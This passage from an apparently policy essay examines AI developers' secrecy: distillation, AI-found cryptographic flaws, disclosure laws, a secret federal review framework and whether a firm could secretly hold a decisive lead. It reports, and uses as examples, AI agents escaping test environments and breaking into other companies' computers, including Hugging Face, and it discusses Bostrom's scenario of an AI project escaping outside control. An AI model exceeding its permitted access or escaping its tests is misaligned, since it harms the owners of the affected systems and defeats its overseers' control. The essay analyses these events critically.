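A published safety report would add almost nothing to this. One billion tokens is about 750 million words, the length of 7,500 reports of 200 pages each, and most of the text in a safety report would be useless for training. A disclosure rule would matter here only if it made developers publish their models' outputs in bulk. The agencies asked for more information sharing, with developers, cloud companies and resellers comparing records, because a campaign spread across several of them is hard for any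 one of them to detect.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson said she hadn't read the specific reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

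The ministry is right that borrowing runs in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. But a company that releases a model's weights invites others to build on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In its reply, the ministry defended distillation but did not answer the charge that Chinese companies evaded those restrictions. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they told American officials in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

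Sources also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether disclosure would help foreign rivals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, had become common in industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. This shows that a few thousand answers can be useful, but not how much distillation has contributed to China's best models.

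The advisory goes further, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but some of its details are hard to reconcile. It dates the distillation behind DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the sources. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

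Neither explanation suggests that published reports are the main problem. If Washington is right, the product itself leaks the most information. If Chinese developers progressed mostly through their own engineering, they would probably discover many of the secret methods anyway. A defender could answer that good engineers are also best able to use a small hint.

### Published methods and scarce chips

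A disclosure rule would help foreign rivals most if it covered training methods. Publishing results would help them less, though results can show which lines of research work, as OpenAI's release of o1 did. The laws in California and Europe don't require developers to publish their training methods, so the concern about foreign rivals is mainly an objection to stricter laws that might come later.

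Chip restrictions offer a rough test of how much protection this kind of secrecy gives. In November 2026 Washington extended its controls to overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the new rules could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

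American developers published about as much in November as in October, and the Chinese companies already knew how to train large models but expected to lack computing power. That suggests a shortage of chips is a larger obstacle for them than ignorance of American methods.

The test is weak, though. These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defenses against distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both the chip curbs and these defenses, so it is unclear how much each contributed. American developers also already keep their best methods secret, so the comparison can't show how quickly Chinese companies would advance if those methods were public.

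Chip restrictions can make secret methods more valuable. Suppose a training run takes a Chinese developer ten months, and an American method would cut the computing it needs by 30 percent, saving three months. If chip restrictions halve the developer's computing power, the run takes 20 months without the method and 14 with it, so the method saves six. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to want efficient training methods kept secret, but no similar reason to want incidents kept secret.

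### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

The strongest example in favor of secrecy comes from cryptography, where a discovery can itself be dangerous. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a shortcut for solving one of these problems, every system that relies on it becomes less safe.

In their statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they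 plausibly could with enough computing power.

The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organizations have to switch to different methods instead of simply updating their software, and that takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans, and many other organizations will be slower. A foreign agency that learned the details in the meantime could use them against everyone who hadn't switched. It could also record encrypted messages now and read them later.

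Even so, the companies promptly told the US government about the discovery and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later the companies confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates.

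The government got the sensitive information, and the public got a warning and a remedy. Complete secrecy would have left banks exposed to anyone who made the same discovery, because a bank that doesn't know its encryption is weak has no reason to hurry to replace it. None of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 clearly covers a mathematical discovery, and ordinary businesses have no general duty to report one, so the companies did more here than ordinary business rules seem to require.

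Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish both without giving attackers anything to exploit. This suggests that decisions about disclosure should depend more on the danger of a particular finding than on its subject.

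The NSA apparently wanted a pause in research as well as secrecy. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped since November. The joint statement mentions no pause, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The Reuters sources also said the agency was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and demanding a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

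Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argued that people trust cryptographic systems because experts have spent decades openly trying to break them, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

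A pause makes the most sense if foreign agencies are more likely to steal a discovery than to make it themselves. Some American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and China can't steal research that nobody has done. But one of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese developers have enough computing power to do the same work, a two-month pause uses up most of the American lead. Keeping the details secret while the research continues does much less harm, because defenders can still learn which systems to replace first.

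### Defense contractors

A confidential report to the US government doesn't reach a foreign rival unless somebody leaks or steals it. The security argument supports keeping some facts from the public but gives a developer little reason to keep them from its own government. Toner made this point in 2025 to the same House subcommittee that heard Villasenor. In testimony published by CSET, her center at Georgetown, she said the government has a critical security interest both in protecting leading AI companies' secrets and in monitoring what they build, and can pursue the two in parallel.

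American companies that hold militarily sensitive technology already have to disclose security information to the government. A contractor that handles classified information needs security clearances for its facility and the employees involved. It must also tell the government about foreign owners and let officials inspect its security. Contractors that hold certain unclassified defense information must report cyberattacks affecting that information to the Defense Department within 72 hours. By contrast, SB 53 doesn't require an AI developer to report a theft of model weights if it injures nobody.

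If publishing a developer's secrets would endanger national security, the developer is comparable to a defense contractor, which tells the government much more than a furniture maker does. The developer could reply that its secrets are no more sensitive than a chemical company's formulas, which foreign competitors also try to steal. It could then consistently claim to owe no more disclosure than an ordinary business, but its national security argument would add little to the ordinary case for trade secrets.

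Defenders argue more convincingly that contractors agree to this scrutiny in exchange for government money, while a developer that spends its own money has not agreed to it. Geo News notes that private employees often need clearances for sensitive government work, but that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

These duties can also arise without a contract. Under US arms export rules, a company that manufactures items on the government's list of military technology has to register with the State Department even if it has no government contract and exports nothing. It also generally needs permission to share controlled technical data with foreign citizens, including those it employs. The government can therefore impose duties on private research it doesn't fund, but such rules have a drawback for AI companies, which employ experts from many countries.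 One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

A developer can accept that the government should know more without accepting every restriction placed on contractors. Requiring a company to report how well it guards its model weights is a much smaller step than deciding who may work on mathematics there.

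The argument also supports disclosure to other governments less strongly. European law lets the AI Office ask American developers for technical documentation, and an American security official could reasonably worry about a copy being held in Brussels. But a developer that sells in Europe exposes Europeans to its risks, so their regulators have a claim to some information too. That claim is stronger for products on sale in Europe than for secret research in California.

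### When officials hold the secret

Governments leak sensitive information. In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. The cryptography case is more encouraging. VandeHei reported that the companies had been talking to the administration since the summer and that the matter stayed secret for months. Press reports of the pause appeared in December but did not reveal how the attacks work.

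Officials can also misuse what they learn. An agency that breaks codes may want to exploit a weakness instead of helping people fix it. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years to use it for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017, and criminals and foreign governments then used it. One of the resulting attacks, WannaCry, hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

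In 2026 the NSA warned the public about the new weaknesses sooner than even the companies had expected. But the next discovery could be more useful for spying, and a right to see it first would let the agency decide again whether to warn the public. VandeHei compared the agency's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of how the government had handled the encryption problem. One safeguard is to tell a civilian agency as well, so that officials without a code-breaking mission can argue for fixing the flaw. In this case the companies also informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian AI testing office.

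However, each additional recipient is another target. If each organization holding a secret has an independent 5 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that it gets out is almost 10 percent with two holders, 23 percent with five, and 40 percent with ten. A developer can fairly object to a law under which a dozen offices receive the same detailed report.

But an official checking whether a company could resist foreign hackers needs to know about its defenses, while one investigating an accident needs to know what happened and why. Neither needs a copy of the model's weights. Officials could examine the most sensitive evidence through the on-site inspections that Toner suggests for auditors. An inspector could still leak secrets or take a bribe, but inspecting the evidence on site would not create another copy for hackers to steal.

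## Whether obeying the law is enough to make secrecy legitimate

The arguments about innovation, rights and foreign rivals depend on showing that keeping a particular fact secret does some good or protects somebody. A developer can instead argue that legislators have decided what companies must disclose, that it obeys them, and that nobody else is entitled to ask for more. Companies like this argument because it appeals to democracy and spares them from justifying each secret separately.

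### The argument in four steps

The argument has four premises:

1. A company may do whatever the law allows.
2. Elected legislatures decide what a company must reveal.
3. A company that reveals what the law requires has done its duty.
4. People who demand more are trying to replace the law with their own preferences.

If all four premises are true, a frontier developer that obeys the law owes no one any further disclosure. But the premises don't show that AI developers should have the same duties as other companies. They also imply that developers had to follow SB 53 once California passed it. Developers can still argue that such a law is unwise, but they can't consistently call it illegitimate while citing the authority of legislatures to defend withholding whatever the law doesn't require them to disclose.

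The best-known source for this view is a 1970 essay by the economist Milton Friedman in the *New York Times Magazine*. Friedman argued that managers work for their shareholders. A manager who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the revenue, although nobody elected him to do either. Friedman thought that people who want companies to spend money this way have failed to persuade a majority of voters and are trying to get what they want without them. A manager who gave away a training method worth $600 million because activists asked for it would fit his description.

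In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath gives a firmer basis for the division of labor between companies and governments. Competition lowers prices and moves resources to where people value them most, but only under certain conditions, and regulation helps maintain those conditions. A company therefore doesn't have to pursue fairness or the general good directly. It can compete hard for profit, and even ruin a rival, without doing anything wrong.

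Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, questions what further disclosure would achieve. In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she observed that public institutions had become more open without becoming more trusted. Deception is what damages trust, she argued, and publishing more information doesn't prevent it. People may even write less honestly when they know everything they write will become public. If she is right, a developer that volunteers more than the law requires could give up valuable secrets and still not be believed.

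Defenders can also point out that people usually demand openness from those who govern them. A government can tax and imprison its citizens, and it acts in their name, so they are entitled to ask for its reasons. A software company does none of this, and anyone who dislikes its secrecy can buy from a competitor. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit would object that unchecked power over others is a kind of domination even if its holder never uses it.

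### Duties that the law leaves out

Neither Friedman nor Heath believed that a company's duties end with the law, so their work supports a secretive company less than it first appears to. Friedman wanted managers to follow ethical custom and to compete without deception or fraud. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's computers and leaves a security hole. Telling the victim would cost the developer $1 million in legal fees and embarrassment and save the victim $20 million. Ordinary custom requires a warning even where no statute does, and a manager who gives one is hardly imposing a private tax on shareholders.

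Heath argues that profit is a sign that a company is doing something useful only if the company doesn't earn it by harming outsiders or exploiting what its customers can't find out. Legislators try to prevent both, but their rules are often crude, late or expensive to enforce. The usual case for profit therefore doesn't cover what a company earns from gaps in the rules. Heath concludes that companies should limit the harm they do to outsiders and reduce the difference between what they know and what their customers know, even where the law doesn't require it. If he is right, the first and third premises are false.

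His view also allows a lot of secrecy. Winning customers with a cheaper training method is what competition is for, so a developer has no duty to share the method with rivals. The duty to speak arises when silence leaves other people exposed to a risk that they don't know about and could reduce.

O'Neill's doubt is mainly about information that its audience can't check. For example, only people who saw the confidential version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could tell how uncertain the company was. O'Neill wanted institutions to answer to people with the time and expertise to ask questions and judge the answers. Her argument therefore counts against relying on published reports, but it supports letting a competent outsider examine the evidence behind them.

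Leading companies have already accepted some duties that no statute imposes. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan after a meeting with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan relies on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies would hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

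A defender of the third premise can reply that a promise creates a new duty without showing that one existed before. That is correct, so the plan can't show what a company that refused to sign would owe. But these six companies can no longer say that obeying the law is all anyone may expect of them.

### Legislators need to know what exists

The second premise is the most important, because the argument gets its authority from a decision by legislators. If no law requires developers to report a sudden jump in research speed, legislators may have considered such a requirement and rejected it, or they may never have heard that such a jump was possible. The absence of a law reflects a decision to let developers keep quiet only in the first case.

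The company that used its best model in secret from January to July, while its rate of progress tripled, could say in August that no law required it to tell anyone. But legislators had no chance to react to the tripling, because the company hid it. The company can't treat the lack of a law as their approval, just as a landlord who plasters over a cracked beam can't treat the lack of a repair order as the building inspector's approval. Immanuel Kant similarly argued that a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once they knew of it.

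Under this objection, a company doesn't have to tell legislators everything. A legislature that knows a certain kind of secret exists can require reports about it without knowing any particular instance, as California did for internal deployment. By late 2026 any legislator could read that developers keep stronger models inside the company and use them to speed up research. The objection is therefore strongest against secrecy about something new, such as an ability nobody expected a model to have. Congress can also subpoena documents and testimony, but it has to know roughly what to ask for and whom to ask.

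Even well-informed legislators are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law about research acceleration. If it starts in January, the company in the example will have done research that would have taken 54 months at its old speed by the time the law passes. If it starts in July, when the company announces the model, the figure is 72 months. The six months of secrecy therefore let the company do another 18 months' worth of research, measured at its old speed, before the law passes.

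### The European exemption for research

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The Act may therefore permit something that its drafters probably never considered.

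The companies have a reasonable case, at least for models that were not yet on sale. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment that aims to gather reliable data. An agent on the open internet is in the real world, but a company whose agent escapes from a simulated environment by accident probably wasn't running a trial of that kind. The Commission may disagree. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

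If the lawyers are right, a developer could obey the act while its agents attacked strangers' computers, and under the third premise it wouldn't have to tell European regulators what happened. But legislators wrote the exclusion to leave scientists and engineers free to work on unfinished products, and they assumed that a product in a laboratory can't hurt people elsewhere. It would be odd to treat their failure to mention escaping agents as a decision that nobody needs to be told about them.

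### Companies that help write the law

Obeying the law is also less to a company's credit if the company helped choose the rules. AI developers and their investors spent heavily on American politics before the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules over separate state laws. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules.

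The industry's campaign spending achieved less than critics feared. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and that groups favoring safety rules did well. It also found that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters want from AI law, but better evidence that a large budget doesn't guarantee friendly legislators.

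Developers also influence laws by supplying ideas and expertise, but they want different things. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, compared their positions. OpenAI wanted a few large states to pass similar laws that Congress would turn into a single national standard. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google proposed an independent body, supported by the industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits. These disagreements make it harder for any one company to get its way and give legislators a reason to ask each company what is wrong with the others' proposals.

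Expertise may give AI developers a bigger advantage than money. Analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's published blueprint for federal AI law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Congress could pass such a law and still leave most of its content undecided. Whoever creates the missing methods would largely decide what companies have to show, and AI developers have the models, staff and data to do it first.

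The resulting laws are still valid. Companies in every industry lobby, and legislators would write worse rules without their input. But a developer that uses knowledge it withholds from legislators to press for a weak disclosure law can't then cite that law as the considered judgment of elected representatives. Heath reaches a related conclusion from his theory of markets, that companies should not oppose regulation that corrects a market failure.

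### What Executive Order 14409 does

The most important federal rules on frontier models in the United States in 2026 came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, rather than from a legislature. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly directs agencies to protect their own computers, organize the search for software flaws and prosecute people who use AI for hacking. Its third section sets up a way for the government to examine new models before release.

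First, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order requires safeguards for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. Officials had 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" that would settle details like these.

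The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. According to Just Security, a legal publication, to create one lawfully the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or ask Congress for a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find a danger. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported another gap in the framework, which doesn't cover open models.

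Several of these gaps would apply to the company with the secret research model. Its model makes AI research faster, but the order's test measures only hacking. The 30 days of access come before a planned release, and the company plans none until July. It could ask the government in January whether the model qualifies, but it doesn't have to. A company could take part in everything the order describes and still keep the model to itself for six months.

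For models that companies do want to sell, the arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI released it generally on July 9, after the administration approved the release.

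The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Yicai that the arrangement is a soft form of compliance that a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. But the export controls came seven weeks before the framework was finished, so they don't prove that the government would punish a company for ignoring it.

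### A framework that the public can't read

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials reviewed the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official said the government doesn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

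Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards the government was using. On September 9, more than two dozen organizations asked the president to publish the framework. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but said the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They worried that a document known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and they wanted Congress to have full access while it works on its own AI bills.

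In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

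On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the government is holding back:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.
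- Another 28 records are messages telling developers which partners may use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from the companies' confidential customer lists.
- The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets. That exemption applies to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either the document had classified parts all along or somebody classified it later. No court had ruled on the refusal when Bot Mutiny described it in November, and by early December no report had appeared that the government had published the framework.

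### Fuller and the king with a secret code

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps its contents secret. His subjects resent this because they can't plan their lives around rules they have never seen. Fuller concluded that a government has to make its rules public, and that if it fails completely to do so, the result isn't really law.

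Fuller argued that rules should be published because people need to know them to follow them, to criticize them, and to tell whether officials are following them. The developers at the August meeting could read the framework, so they largely know the rules they need to follow. But a small company that wasn't invited can't prepare for the review, and the public can't judge whether the rules are strict enough or whether officials apply them equally. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other's. Without the rules or the list of partners, an outsider couldn't detect this.

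A defender might answer that Fuller was writing about rules that people must obey, while the framework is voluntary and closer to a contract. Businesses and governments often sign confidential contracts. This is a good reply to the charge that the framework is secret law, but a defender who uses it can no longer argue from legality, because no legislature has required anything and a developer that follows a voluntary framework hasn't obeyed a law. If companies can't really refuse, the framework works like law even though it was never published or voted on by Congress.

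Following the framework can still count in a developer's favor. It shows that the company cooperated with officials whose job is to protect the country, and it would be unfair to blame the company for a delay or restriction they asked for. But the developer can't tell the public that its model met a standard set by the people's representatives, because those representatives didn't set the standard and the public can't find out what it requires.

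The government could publish the framework without publishing everything connected with it. The US tax agency publishes the rules on what people owe but keeps secret the formula that helps it choose whose returns to examine. Officials could likewise publish who reviews a model, how long the review may last, how a company can appeal and what happens if the 30 days run out (a question raised in Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*). They could still keep the hacking test secret so that developers can't train a model to pass it.

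Bank supervisors also keep the grades they give banks secret, but the rules banks must follow are public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* stresses that people outside a bank need to know what counts as a violation.

The framework also weakens the claim that companies don't govern. When a developer and the government decide together which hospitals, banks and utilities may first use a powerful hacking model to find their own weaknesses, they are distributing protection from attack. People in most countries expect officials to explain such decisions. That expectation falls mainly on the government, but a company that helps make the decisions can't dismiss it by saying it only sells software.

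### Whether the process works

Defenders have a strong reply, which is that voters and legislators seem able to strengthen the existing rules if they are too weak. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, so legislators evidently knew enough to act. Members of the House have introduced a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November elections, and the firm expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

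The fourth premise is also partly true. Pressure groups, like companies, are unelected, and Friedman was right to be suspicious of people who try to get from managers what they could not get from voters. It would be troubling if a few activists could decide which secrets a developer must publish.

But asking for information is different from asking for a policy. Someone can want legislators to know how fast AI research is moving without wanting them to ban anything, and people on both sides of the regulation debate signed the letter about the framework. A demand for information also goes through the democratic process when it is meant to inform legislators. Friedman's objection applies much better to a critic who wants a company to stop its research because voters have refused to stop it.

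The evidence that the process works also comes almost entirely from facts that companies chose to reveal or could not hide. The Center for American Progress traces the executive order to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos, which its staff had already been using for weeks, was unusually good at hacking. The administration issued the order about two months later. Pressure to publish the framework grew after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the companies had disclosed neither fact, legislators and voters might have been just as willing to act, but they would have had less information to act on.

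The argument from legality therefore holds only if lawmakers can learn enough to act in time, a condition its premises don't mention. When they can, a company that follows the rules has a good claim to be left alone, even if its critics would have chosen different rules. Ordinary businesses usually meet this condition without trying. If a furniture maker's dangerous chair injures someone, the victim complains, and legislators have years to respond before many more people are hurt.

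A frontier developer meets the condition less reliably, because it can work for months on something that no outsider sees and that changes faster than a legislature can vote. Telling an official or a legislative committee in confidence, rather than publishing, might be enough if the recipient can alert the people who write the law. But a developer that keeps lawmakers from learning about its most important risks can't justify its silence by saying that they didn't ask.

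## Whether any firm could hold a decisive lead in secret

Obeying the law is a weak defense if a developer can work for months on something lawmakers can't see. Defenders of ordinary secrecy can reply that a few months of secret work hardly matter, because no company could use them to escape the control of its rivals or government.

People who doubt that a firm could hold a decisive lead in secret make two predictions. They expect outsiders to learn quickly about any hidden advantage in capability, and they expect competition to prevent any company from getting so far ahead that rivals and governments could no longer check it. If they are right, a secretive AI developer might still cause accidents, but it would be no more likely to seize power than a secretive drug company.

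### How a lead gets out

A firm can lose its lead when researchers change employers and take what they know with them, or when rivals find the same ideas independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and GCHQ classified the method. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered essentially the same thing in 1977 and published it, and it later helped make online shopping secure. GCHQ lost its four-year lead without a leak, but the lead stayed secret while it lasted, since the agency didn't reveal Cocks's discovery until 1997.

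Products also reveal what a company's models can do. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it and train their own models on its answers, as some Chinese developers have done. Computing power is hard to hide as well. A frontier data center takes a long time to build, uses as much electricity as a city and shows up in satellite photographs. Paying for it usually means telling investors something, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

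AI that does research weakens several of these channels. Copies of a model don't take jobs elsewhere, and the company can record everything they write. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of passing it to a rival within six months. A leak is almost certain if 500 researchers know the secret, but the chance falls to about 18 percent if only 20 people directing many AI agents know it. Customers also can't test or copy a model that the company never sells.

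Satellites can show how big a data center is, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running automated research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considered how countries could verify an agreement to pause AI development. It warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that any developer that quietly continued could inherit the lead.

A secret can also reach rivals without reaching the public. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people. Soviet spies sent its designs to Moscow, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. AI methods could spread through the industry while legislators heard nothing. That would shrink the leading company's advantage, but it wouldn't help outsiders supervise the industry. An employee could go public, but after years of exaggerated claims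 about AI, people might doubt a report that a company's AI had begun to improve itself.

### Hanson, Bostrom and Kokotajlo

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that AI progress will be widely shared. In a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that technologies improve through many small innovations, which spread as companies trade, hire and imitate. An AI project buys tools from other companies and builds on their ideas. To get far ahead, it would have to improve faster on its own than the rest of the world combined. Hanson accepted that one team could do this if a single discovery were worth thousands of ordinary ones. He later looked for evidence of this in academic citations and concluded that a few big discoveries matter about as much in machine learning as in other fields.

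In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how one AI project could pull ahead of the others. In his account, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of the next step. Once an AI system supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress speeds up unless the steps get harder at least as fast. Bostrom expected competing projects to be a few months to a few years apart. If an AI system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would finish this transition before the next one started. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

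Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. Even very large leads can fall short of that standard. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union did, but could not dictate Soviet policy in that time. Bostrom thought an AI system might exploit such a lead more fully than a human government would, because it might have fewer doubts and less trouble coordinating its own actions. A company could escape control with a smaller advantage, if it could defeat or evade the particular governments and competitors able to stop it.

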